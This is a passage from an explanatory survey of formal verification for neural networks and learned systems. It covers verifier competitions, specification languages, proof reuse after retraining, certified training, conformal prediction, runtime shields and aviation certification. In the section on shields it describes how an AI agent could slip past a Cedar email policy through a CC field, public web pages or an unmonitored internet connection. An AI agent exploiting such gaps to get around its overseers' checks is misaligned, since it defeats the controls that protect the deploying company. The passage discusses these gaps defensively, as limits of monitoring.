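The competition also allows very little computation. A company that trains a model on thousands of GPUs could use more than one GPU for 100 seconds to verify it. More computation would settle more instances, but in the worst case each undecided ReLU doubles the work, so a thousand times as much computation would handle only about ten more of them. VNN-COMP is not designed to measure how many more instances could be settled in practice with much more computation.

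Many safety-critical networks are small, and for these there is hardly any size gap, which is the best reply to the ratios. LSNC-ReLU concerns a controller that has to return a simulated drone to a stable state, and its network has 275 parameters. The cersyve networks, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, are meant to guarantee the safety of control systems in every state within set limits, which is a much more useful property than local robustness around one image. The Collins RUL networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, estimate how long an aircraft component will last, and seven tools solved that whole benchmark.

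The same reply doesn't work for a car's vision system. The competition's YOLO benchmark is based on a real object detector, but the benchmark's designers replaced the detector's main part with a much smaller network and shrank the images to 52 by 52 pixels.

### How long new architectures wait

Coverage delay looks much better than the size gap. The table uses the earliest verifiers found for this history, so earlier ones may exist for convolutional and recurrent networks.

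| Architecture | Introduced | Sound verifier | Delay | First VNN-COMP benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 1989 | By 2018 | Up to 29 years | 2020 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 1997 | By 2019 | Up to 22 years | None listed by 2026 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | February 2020 | Under 3 years | 2023 |

Several research groups already had working tools to extend when transformers arrived, so the delay for transformers is more relevant to future architectures than the two long delays.

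The extension was still difficult, as *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) explains, because transformers multiply and divide uncertain values by each other. Suppose $x$ and $y$ both lie between 1 and 3. Since $(x-1)(y-1)$ and $(x-1)(3-y)$ can't be negative, multiplying them out gives

$$x + y - 1 \;\le\; xy \;\le\; 3x + y - 3.$$

These bounds are linear, so a verifier can use them much as it uses the lines around a ReLU. At $x = y = 2$, they put the product between 3 and 5, when it is 4. A transformer does many such multiplications in every layer, and the errors build up.

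Researchers are still working on tighter bounds, for softmax in *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and for whole transformers in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applies interval bounds to recurrent computations on inputs of unlimited length.

α,β-CROWN's software library now supports all three architectures in the table, along with many individual operators. A new architecture that only rearranges those operators may therefore need no new mathematics. Support varies a lot between tools, however, and only six of the thirteen entrants in 2026 solved any ViT instance.

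### A specification language for a moving format

Entrants in VNN-COMP read properties written in a common language, VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists serious faults in the first version. It had no precise grammar, so different tools accepted different variants. It did not specify whether a network's numbers were real or floating-point. It also allowed only one network, with one input and one output. Anyone who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them first, so the tool verified the merged file rather than the files used in the product.

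Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, number types and support for several networks. This fragment compares an old network with a retrained one of the same structure:

```
(declare-network old
  (declare-input  X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network new (isomorphic-to old)
  (declare-input  U float32 [1])
  (declare-output V float32 [1]))
(assert (== X[0] U[0]))
(assert (> (- V[0] Y[0]) 0.1))
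```

VNN-LIB specifications describe a counterexample. Here the verifier looks for an input on which the new output exceeds the old one by more than 0.1, and the retrained network passes if no such input exists.

The networks themselves come in a format called ONNX, which keeps changing and has no formal definition of what its operators compute. Roy and colleagues therefore defined VNN-LIB 2.0 in terms of a short list of things it needs from any model format, such as its number types and the function that each model computes. When ONNX changes, somebody has to update its description, but the specification language stays the same. A VNN-LIB file also does not name a particular model file, so developers can reuse it after retraining a network if the inputs and outputs keep their form. Roy and colleagues used the proof assistant Agda to check that their definitions are consistent.

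The weak point is the description of ONNX. A working group has been writing a formal definition of part of the format since 2024 but has not announced a release date. VNN-LIB has spread quickly. Every benchmark in the 2026 regular track had a version 2.0 specification, and most tools could read most of these specifications.

### When both answers earn points

Rounding left a gap in Reluplex's guarantee, and it causes problems even when the specification is precise. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance. Suppose a property covers inputs from 0 to 1 and fails only above 1.00001. One tool could get credit for correctly proving the property, and another for submitting 1.00002 as a counterexample.

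In 2026, the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs. They ran every counterexample through a fixed version of the ONNX software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but its answer could not count against a tool that reported a proof.

Contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, and this seems to have happened. On 50 instances about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck got credit for 17 counterexamples. At least one of those 17 must concern a property that α,β-CROWN got credit for proving. The tolerance on outputs probably explains this. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule is a compromise, since the reference run also rounds its results.

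### Proofs about language models

In the safeNLP benchmark, verification tools check a small classifier but not the language model that supplies its input. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the classifier uses to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. The tools prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in a box containing the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases.

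*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved how accurate complete, though very small, transformers were over all possible inputs. This is a much broader claim than local robustness. Each transformer had one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and its task was to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

The networks have $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to run them all. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs, so they first worked out how the networks did the task. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies whichever number gets the most. When the input is 10, 20, 30 and 40, the 40 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as the 30. When the input is 62, 62, 62 and 63, the 63 gets only about 53 per cent of the total,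 so the hard part of the proof is covering inputs where the largest number is only slightly larger than the others.

This explanation reduces the number of cases to check. One proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and derives a worst-case bound for the rest. The table gives averages for 151 trained networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
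| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Examine inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid more cases | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The last needs even less arithmetic, but its guarantee is much weaker because the explanation doesn't fit the network exactly. Whatever the explanation leaves out looks like noise, and a proof has to assume that the noise combines in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that this worst case can grow quickly from one component to the next, even when the actual noise is small. They see this growth as a key obstacle to larger proofs, and a model with dozens of layers would have far more components than theirs.

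For now, the method may be more useful as a test of explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use because a more accurate explanation should allow a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

By autumn 2026, researchers were trying several other approaches. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) works on translating transformers into simpler mathematical machines. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works on extending findings about one input to a region around it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Ladner and Althoff applied verifiers to parts of real language models, mainly GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

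Ladner and Althoff studied the simplified stand-ins that researchers use to interpret a language model. A stand-in imitates one part of the model, and each of its units, called features, is supposed to represent a recognisable concept. These interpretations can be fragile. In one example, the most active features for a sentence were about growing a pathogen, but replacing one word with a synonym made features about workplace culture the most active.

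To measure how closely a stand-in follows the model, Ladner and Althoff built a region around the values that a sentence and its variants produce in one layer. A verifier then bounded the difference between the stand-in and the real layer throughout that region. In GPT-2's first layer, the typical bound was just under 1, about as much as synonyms could change the layer's own values. The bounds were larger in later layers. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind reduced its bound by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were certain to stay among the top 20 when the wording changed. Some of that instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of the smallest rewordings.

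The version of GPT-2 that Ladner and Althoff used has about 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG-16, but verifiers cannot yet handle the whole model. The regions they checked are based on sampled values in each layer, not on a proof about the earlier layers. To join the separate proofs, they propose showing that every possible output of one block falls inside the region already checked for the next. For the stand-in at layer 6, the region they could check was about five times too small for this.

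## 2016–2026: proposals for verifying systems that keep changing

Even a verifier that could handle a whole language model would have a new model to check about two months later. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), at the University of California, Berkeley, raised this problem early. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, the second version of their July 2016 paper, argued that formal methods had to change to cope with systems that learn.

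### Five obstacles and a braking car

A verifier traditionally starts from a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. Seshia and colleagues argued that machine learning makes all three hard to write down. Their main example in a 2022 revision of their paper was a car with automatic emergency braking. A neural network detects obstacles in camera images, and an ordinary controller applies the brakes when an obstacle is too close.

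| Obstacle | In the braking car | Proposed response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modelling the environment | If the model lets other drivers do anything, a crash is always possible and every check fails | Work out what the car has to assume about traffic, and monitor those assumptions on the road |
| Writing the specification | Nobody can define a pedestrian mathematically | Specify the whole car instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from any object |
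| Modelling a system that learns | One image contains 1.8 million colour values, and the network may have 60 million parameters | Replace the network with a simpler approximation, and use learners that explain their predictions |
| Building faster tools | Tests need realistic traffic, and some requirements involve probabilities | Generate random scenes within formal limits, and calculate probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers |
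| Designing the system to be correct from the start | The car has to stay safe when the network makes a mistake | Derive components from the specification, and combine proofs with checks during driving |

Of these proposals, specifying the whole car helps most with change. A requirement to keep a minimum distance does not refer to the neural network, so it stays the same when engineers retrain the network. But the proof still needs an assumption about the network, perhaps that it detects every object within 40 metres, and this brings back the problem of defining an object. The 2022 revision suggested deriving such assumptions automatically from the requirement for the whole car. Engineers would then know what the network has to do, but they would still have to show that the network does it.

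Seshia and colleagues saw two ways to deal with a learner that changes. Engineers could design the original proof to allow for future changes, or reverify the system incrementally after each change. Their paper was mostly a research agenda, and even in the 2022 revision they described the results so far as only a start.

### Safety as something to renew

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) went further in *R2AI*, a position paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, arguing that safety should evolve along with a system instead of being a "one-time guarantee". They modeled this idea on the immune system, which gets better at fighting infections through exposure to them. They thought formal guarantees often fall short in open-ended environments because nobody can anticipate every new risk.

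Under this plan, developers first verify that a system is within a defined safety margin. They then upgrade it while exposing it to simulated attacks, using feedback to keep it inside the margin. Repeating this is supposed to keep later versions safe "by induction". If the system shows dangerous behaviour that the margin did not allow for, developers halt it, redefine the margin and rebuild from a verified checkpoint.

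Mathematical induction works because each step is certain. A simulated attack can show that an upgrade is unsafe, but one that survives every attack may still have an undiscovered fault. If each upgrade independently had a 99 per cent chance of staying within the margin, 50 in a row would have only about a 60 per cent chance of all doing so. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison with immunity is weak because living things can tolerate individual failures, whereas one catastrophic failure of an advanced AI system could be irreversible.

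The argument that one proof at launch is not enough seems right. But the proposed plan makes fast re-verification more important, since it needs a verified version at the start and after every recovery.

### What survives a small change

Developers often alter a network after training it, whether by *pruning* (removing weights that matter little), *quantizing* (storing the weights with fewer digits) or *fine-tuning* (training it a little further on new examples). These changes can affect weights throughout the network, so the old bounds no longer apply. The way the old proof divided the problem into cases may still be useful.

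Take the earlier network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with inputs between −1 and 1 and the claim that $y$ is at most 2.5. Branch and bound needed five bound calculations: one for the whole problem, two after the first split and two after the second. Only three of these, the final cases, are needed for the finished proof. Suppose fine-tuning changes one weight:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.1x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

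A fresh proof would again take five calculations, but a verifier that starts from the old final cases needs only three:

| Input to first ReLU | Input to second ReLU | New upper bound on $y$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | Either sign | 2 |
| Positive | Positive | 2.1 |
| Positive | Negative | 2.1 |

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) built this idea into a tool called IVAN, which also drops splits that hardly improved the bounds in the old proof. In the paper's example with four ReLUs, a fresh proof takes nine calculations, reusing the final cases takes five, and dropping a poor split as well takes three. The method is sound because the remaining cases still cover every possibility and IVAN recalculates the bound for each.

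An earlier tool called FANC reuses a different part of the proof. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) considers an attacker who can change any two-by-two patch of a handwritten digit. There are 729 possible patches, so each image needs 729 proofs. FANC shares work between them by building a *template*, a box of values partway through the network that all lead to the right answer.

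In FANC's toy example, the template allows one value to lie between 0.5 and 3.5 and another between −2 and 1. One set of inputs produces ranges of 1.5 to 2.5 and −2 to −1, which fit inside the template, so the verifier can skip the remaining layers. If an update reduces one weight from 5 to 4, the first range becomes 1.5 to 2.4 and still fits. FANC needs to check only once that the template leads to the right answer in the updated network, and every set of inputs whose ranges fit inside the template can rely on that check.

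FANC verified quantized networks up to 4.1 times as fast as the standard method, with a median of 1.55. The speedup was smaller, mostly between 1.1 and 2.3 times, when Ugare and colleagues included the time to build the templates and verify the original network. IVAN's average speedup was 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. It did best on hard problems, one of which went from 76 seconds to under two. A later tool, Olive, uses the old proof to estimate which cases are most likely to contain a counterexample and checks those first. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Olive beat IVAN when a counterexample existed and matched it otherwise.

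Proof reuse shortens re-verification, but not by much. *Proof Sharing and Transfer for Boosting Neural Network Verification* (Singh, 2022) put the number of specifications for a safety-critical network at roughly 10,000 to 100,000. At 100 seconds each, 100,000 specifications would take one machine 116 days. IVAN's average speed-up on image classifiers would reduce that to 48 days, but a company could save as much time by renting two more machines, because the proofs can run in parallel. Reuse barely narrows the size gap, because the verifier still has to handle the whole network at least once.

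Templates can also speed up verification only so much, because the verifier always has to process the layers before the template. If each of seven layers takes equally long and the template comes after the third, the verifier can be at most 7/3, or about 2.3, times as fast. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that the benefit varied widely and sometimes disappeared, even when the tool only shared proofs between questions about the same unchanged network. A template has to treat a ReLU as undecided if it is undecided in any of the proofs that share the template. When different questions leave different ReLUs undecided, the template becomes too imprecise to prove anything. Their tool predicts when templates are worth using, and on average ran 1.13 times as fast as earlier template reuse.

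### After full retraining

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN's limits by randomly changing every weight in five networks. The table shows IVAN's speed relative to a fresh proof, so a number below 1 means that reuse was slower.

| Network | Weights changed by 2% | By 5% | By 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
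| Photographs, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wider | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deeper | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Ugare and colleagues considered even the 2 per cent change larger overall than the changes that quantization, pruning and fine-tuning make in practice. But their timings covered quantized and randomly altered networks, so they do not directly show how well reuse works after fine-tuning. FANC showed a similar limit on one digit classifier, where it was 2.8 times as fast as verifying from scratch with 60 per cent of the weights pruned, but barely faster at 70 per cent. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies proof reuse to a solver similar to Reluplex and also predicts that the benefit will depend on the size of the change.

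Full retraining is probably too large a change for these tools. It usually starts from new random weights, so a feature that one ReLU detected in the old network may move to a different ReLU or spread over several. A verifier could still soundly start from the old cases, but they would be a poor guide to useful splits. If the architecture changes, some of the ReLUs in the old cases may no longer exist. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses a definition of incremental verification that requires the same architecture and similar parameters. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) keeps the network fixed and reuses information only between related questions about it.

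Comparing the outputs of the old and retrained networks is more promising. If the old output is at most 2.5, and a verifier proves that the new output never differs from it by more than 0.1, then the new output is at most 2.6, whatever the architecture. But the verifier has to analyze both networks together, and the comparison doesn't help if the retraining was meant to change the outputs.

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, used a related comparison for randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input. Suppose the winning answer had a probability of at least 0.99 in the old network, and the updated network agrees with the old one on 1,000 new noisy copies. Then, with 99.9 per cent confidence, the networks disagree on less than 0.7 per cent of all noisy copies, so the answer's probability in the updated network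 is above 0.983. With noise of σ = 0.5, the guaranteed radius falls from 1.16 to about 1.06. The update takes 1,000 comparisons instead of the usual 100,000 samples.

The method was up to 4.1 times as fast as fresh sampling on quantized and pruned networks. The same arithmetic would work for a new architecture only if the old and new networks nearly always agreed. If they disagreed on 10 per cent of the noisy copies, the guaranteed radius would fall to about 0.61, and fresh sampling would probably be better.

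### Training for the proof

Engineers who verify ordinary software usually have to accept the program as it is. Komendantskaya and colleagues pointed out that many different networks can do the same task about equally well, so a company can choose to deploy one that is easier to verify. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) used pruning to make networks easier to verify. Complete verifiers could rarely settle, within ten minutes, questions about fully connected networks with about 50,000 connections. Removing whole neurons made every network in the study verifiable with some combinations of settings and tools.

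Certified training makes the verifier's calculations part of training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training images. Certified training also uses the verifier to calculate a bound on how bad the output could be under any permitted change to each image, and adjusts the weights to improve that bound.

The two-ReLU network shows how certified training can make verification easier but reduce accuracy. Before fine-tuning, its true maximum was 2, but interval bounds could guarantee only that the output was at most 4. The network $y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ has the same true maximum, and interval bounds find it exactly, so they prove that $y$ is at most 2.5 without splitting. Certified training pushes networks in this direction. But the new network ignores $x_2$, so at $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ it returns 0, while the original returns 1. This will cause mistakes if $x_2$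 matters for the task.

Training networks to be provably robust can greatly reduce their accuracy. In 2022, Mark Müller and colleagues at ETH Zurich published SABR, a training method that calculates bounds over small parts of the permitted region instead of all of it. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 per pixel labelled about 79 per cent of the test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for about 63 per cent of all test images. For changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to about 52 and 35 per cent. Ordinary training can reach more than 95 per cent accuracy on the same photographs, but without a useful guarantee of robustness.

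Some newer methods, such as TAPS, give up soundness during training. TAPS combines interval bounds with simulated attacks, which estimate the worst case more closely but can miss it. This does not weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

Certified training narrows the size gap somewhat and shortens re-verification, because it lets the same verifier handle networks it otherwise couldn't. FANC's tests used only robustly trained networks because the verifier usually failed on the others. But certified training needs a bounding rule for every new operator, so it doesn't shorten coverage delay. The proofs still cover only small changes to particular images.

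Developers have to repeat the computation for certified training each time they retrain. In *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, Vaishnavi et al. (2022) trained a new network to imitate a robust older one, which made certified training eight times as fast on average across three generations of architecture. The new network gains much of the old one's robustness but not its proof, so developers still have to certify it separately.

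### Guarantees that hold on average

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, gives a much weaker guarantee but can be used with a model of any size. Suppose a network classifies road signs. Engineers keep 999 labelled photographs out of training. They give each one a score of one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, and take the 900th-smallest score as a cut-off. For a new photograph, the system returns every label that scores no higher than the cut-off, which may be one label, several or occasionally none.

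If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Therefore

$$P(\text{the returned set contains the correct label}) \ge \frac{900}{1000} = 90\%.$$

The argument does not depend on what happens inside the network, so it holds for networks of any size and for those with new operators. After full retraining, engineers can run the 999 photographs through the new network and calculate a new cut-off, often within minutes. The guarantee fails if the photographs have been used in training, because the network may then do better on them than on new ones.

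Conformal prediction does well on all three measures of keeping pace, but it guarantees only that its sets of labels will contain the correct one often enough on average, not for any particular photograph. If nine-tenths of the photographs were taken in daytime, the sets could contain the correct label for 95 per cent of those and only 45 per cent of the night-time ones, and the average would still be 90 per cent.

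If the data shift so that half the photographs were taken on winter nights, the system will return the correct label only 70 per cent of the time, although neither the network nor the cut-off has changed. An attacker who chooses difficult photographs can lower that rate much further.

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore the guarantee by giving some of the set-aside examples more weight, provided engineers know how much more common each kind of input has become. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed moving the cut-off up or down after each result. This keeps the long-run error rate near its target even if the data keep shifting. However, the system must receive the correct answer soon after each prediction, and its error rate can still be too high for a while after a sudden change.

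Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied conformal prediction to language models in 2024. Their method removes the less certain claims from an answer until what remains is entirely correct with a chosen probability, such as 80 or 90 per cent. This probability is an average across questions, and it may not hold if users start asking different kinds of questions.

### A small program in front of a large model

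Seshia and colleagues' other option was to allow for future changes in advance. The simplest way is to assume that the model might do anything, and to prove properties of a small program, called a *runtime monitor*, that checks the model's actions. Researchers often call the monitor a *shield* if it replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. An older design called Simplex similarly pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified backup.

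Suppose a car is moving at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes slow it at rate $b$. It needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop. Every tenth of a second, a neural network proposes a command. The shield allows the command only if the car will still have room to stop afterwards, even if it is full acceleration. Otherwise, the shield applies the brakes.

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 m/s² and a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop. After another tenth of a second at full acceleration, it will have travelled 2 metres and will need another 25.8 metres to stop. The shield therefore allows the network's command when the gap is 30 metres but brakes when it is 27.

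The proof is by mathematical induction, and each step is certain if the assumptions hold. The car starts with enough room to stop, and any command that the shield allows leaves it with enough room. While the car brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so it never runs out of room. Replacing the network doesn't affect the proof, so re-verification time is zero as long as the shield and its assumptions stay the same. Neither coverage delay nor the size gap matters for this property.

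The assumptions are the weak point. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 4 m/s², so it would need 50 metres to stop instead of 25. The shield also depends on an accurate distance to the obstacle. If this distance comes from a neural network that fails to detect a pedestrian, the shield will let the car keep going.

Shields for AI agents can often get more reliable information, because an agent's requests to other software are already structured data. In December 2025, Amazon announced a preview of Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running AI agents. It checks an agent's requests to use tools against rules in Cedar, the partly verified language mentioned earlier, before the tools run. A rule against sending email outside a company without approval might look like this:

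```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"SendEmail", resource)
unless {
  context.recipientDomain == "example.com" ||
  context.approvedByHuman
};
```

A `forbid` rule in Cedar overrides any rule that permits the same action. The company can therefore replace the agent's language model without changing the rule, which will still block the action whatever text the new model produces.

However, the rule covers only what it mentions. If the email tool also has a CC field, the agent can copy in an outsider while the main recipient is a colleague. It can also write confidential information to a public web page if another rule permits it. The check doesn't help if the agent has an internet connection that bypasses it. A proof about the rule also doesn't show that the agent does its job well, since a shield that blocked every request would also satisfy the rule.

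New tools can also make old rules inadequate. Suppose a company had written its rules before Claude's Microsoft 365 link could send email. Cedar blocks any action that no rule permits, so if the rules permitted only searching and reading, the agent could not have sent email until someone allowed it. If a rule permitted everything the link could do, the agent could have sent email immediately.

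## Which method to use at which stage of development

A shield can stop a car or an AI agent from taking a forbidden action, but someone still has to check whether the system does its job. Many engineers therefore treat formal methods as one tool among several, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic has taken a similar view of safety work on advanced AI. Which tool to use depends on the stage of development, which can mean a step in building one system, such as writing requirements or testing on real hardware. It can also mean how settled a technology is, in which case the usual advice is to model and test new designs and to prove properties of mature ones.

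### Young designs and settled ones

Spending three months proving a component correct is a waste of time if its designers will replace it next month. Some past projects fit this advice. Amazon's engineers considered full proof impractical for the fast-changing ShardStore, and even a small change to seL4 could take a person-year of proof work.

But the s2n proofs survived daily changes to the code, because software reran them automatically and engineers rarely had to repair them. So the advice holds for proofs that people maintain by hand, and much less for proofs that software can rerun. It also applies to proof, not to formal methods in general. Amazon's TLA+ models, for example, were most useful while engineers could still easily change the design.

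A technology also doesn't become provable just by getting older. Transformers are nearly ten years old, yet verifiers can still handle only tiny ones. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb (2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and still found trouble with large models and little real-world validation.

Engineers can run a proof about a learned component late in development, but they have to plan for it before training. That is when they decide how many inputs the network has, how big it is and whether to use certified training, and these decisions largely determine whether a verifier can finish. If they wait for the design to settle, a proof may no longer be feasible.

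### An aircraft that taxis itself

A March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes an experimental system that Boeing has been researching to steer an airliner between the gate and the runway. The system receives ground control's instructions by radio, reads them back, plans a route and asks the pilots to confirm it. It then controls the thrust, steering and brakes while a laser scanner checks for obstacles. The pilots can take over at any time.

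EASA's account covers Boeing's requirements and hazard analysis but gives no verification results. The table extends the example to later stages, assuming that one neural network steers and another recognises obstacles in camera images.

| Stage | What a formal method can establish | What other methods do better | What makes the result obsolete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | No sequence of radio messages lets the aircraft cross a runway without clearance | Hazard analysis and interviews with pilots find dangers that nobody has listed | A new kind of instruction or a higher speed limit |
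| Data preparation | The data meet their stated ranges, and no test image is also a training image | Experts and statistics show whether the images resemble real airports | A new camera or a new airport |
| Training | Certified training keeps worst-case bounds small | Validation tests show whether the network is accurate enough | New data or a new architecture |
| Checking the trained network | Steering stays within limits for every position and heading | Simulation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to cause failures) explore snow, glare and odd vehicles | Any retraining |
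| Integration | Conversion for the aircraft's computer changes the output by no more than a set amount | Tests on the real hardware expose delays and sensor faults | A new processor, compiler or mathematics library |
| Release | Each proof refers to the exact version going into the aircraft | Supervised trials show how pilots use the system | Any later change to the files |
| Operation | A monitor enforces a written limit on each command | Incident reports and recorded data reveal drift and misuse | New conditions, even if the software stays the same |

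Formal methods probably give the most benefit for the least effort at the requirements stage. Suppose the pilots confirm a route across a runway, and ground control tells the aircraft to hold just before they activate the system. If the system stores the confirmed route separately from the latest instruction, it might set off across the runway. A model checker can try every order of these events before anyone has collected any images.

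Simple physics also turns a requirement for the whole aircraft into one for the obstacle detector. Boeing's hazard analysis expects other traffic to keep to 30 knots, and 10 in turns. If the automatic system also drives at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, reacts within a second and brakes at 2 m/s², it needs

$$15.4 + \frac{15.4^2}{2 \times 2} \approx 75 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The detector therefore has to report any stationary obstacle at least 75 metres away. Raising the speed limit by five knots would increase this to 99 metres, and a detector that passed its tests at 75 metres would need new ones.

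For the data, EASA wants engineers to evaluate the trained network across all pairs of operating conditions. Say there are ten conditions, such as visibility and sun angle, each divided into five bands. That makes 1,125 pairs of bands, which is easy to cover, but nearly 9.8 million full combinations. Tests can therefore cover snow with low sun, and low sun with a wet surface, without including all three together. A program can prove that the tests include every pair, but not that the missing combinations are harmless.

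### What a test can guarantee

EASA also asks for a guaranteed limit on how much worse a network may do in use than in development. One classical formula bounds the gap between the error rate on $n$ training examples and the true error rate:

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns a family of models can fit, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With a million training examples, $\delta$ = 0.01 and $d$ = 10,000, the true error rate could be up to 23 percentage points higher. With $d$ = 500,000, it could be up to 83 points higher, which makes the bound useless. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks.

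A separate test set does much better. If engineers test the finished network on $m$ new examples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\text{true error} \le \text{test error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 50,000 test images and the same $\delta$, the margin is only 0.7 points, however large the network is. Testing therefore gives a far stronger mathematical guarantee on this question than theory about the training process does. Like the guarantee of conformal prediction, this one holds on average and assumes that the test images are a fair sample of what the aircraft will meet.

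The guarantee also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network. On a project for a camera-based landing aid, separate groups created the training and test sets, and nobody labelled the test images until the test phase. EASA warns that if engineers retrain after a poor result, they may need a new, independent test set. Testing therefore has a re-verification time too, which can be long if collecting new images requires more flights.

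### Checking, converting and watching the network

Terrier distinguishes learned systems by whether they have a formal specification, and the aircraft has one of each. The steering network takes a few numbers, such as the distance from the centreline and the heading. Engineers can require that it never steer further left when the aircraft is already left of the line and pointing left, and a verifier can check this for every permitted input. Nobody can specify the obstacle detector this way, so a verifier can check only its robustness to defined changes, such as a change in brightness. Terrier also suggests using a simulator as the specification, since it records where it placed each obstacle, but a proof based on it would cover only simulated scenes, which may differ from real ones.

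Proofs about small control networks can reveal important faults. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) reported on a Boeing collision-avoidance network that engineers checked with the verifier Marabou. The network always turned away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it could fail to turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance.

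For ordinary software, testers measure how much of the code their tests have run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage of a neural network, so this measure is worthless for neural networks. Formal tools can help testers choose better cases. EASA suggests having a solver search for inputs that fool the network, then adding them to the training data. Finding no more such inputs would prove that none remain only if the solver's search was complete.

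Converting a trained network to run on the aircraft's computer can invalidate earlier verification. Suppose a verifier proved that the trained network never steers by more than 9.8 degrees, and the limit is 10. If engineers can prove that the converted network's output differs from the original's by at most 0.1 degrees on every input, it still meets the limit. Running both versions on the test images would show only that they agree on those images. EASA expects engineers to need specialised methods for this step, and gives formal methods as an example. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, changing the computer later requires an analysis of which checks to repeat, and the old approval does not automatically carry over.

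EASA's rules for ready-made models would be much harder to apply to a language model. They require a company that builds a ready-made model into an aircraft to identify the functions it does not need and prepare to switch them off. In a general-purpose language model, the same weights serve many functions, so the company would probably have to block the unwanted ones from outside the model.

Once the aircraft is in service, monitoring matters more than another proof about the same network. The landing aid records its inputs and outputs and disables its guidance when an image looks unlike the training data or its uncertainty is high. EASA does not accept networks that keep learning in use, so the network stays fixed between approvals but improves more slowly.

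### How aviation divides the work

Aircraft software engineers traditionally work down from requirements to code and back up through tests, a process they draw as a V. EASA's process for learned components, called *learning assurance*, looks like a W. The first V runs from requirements through data and training to checks on the trained network. The second covers converting the network, checking the converted version and integrating it. EASA anticipates using formal methods mainly to test robustness and to show that conversion has preserved the network's properties. For testing robustness, it considers them promising but so far "limited to local evaluations".

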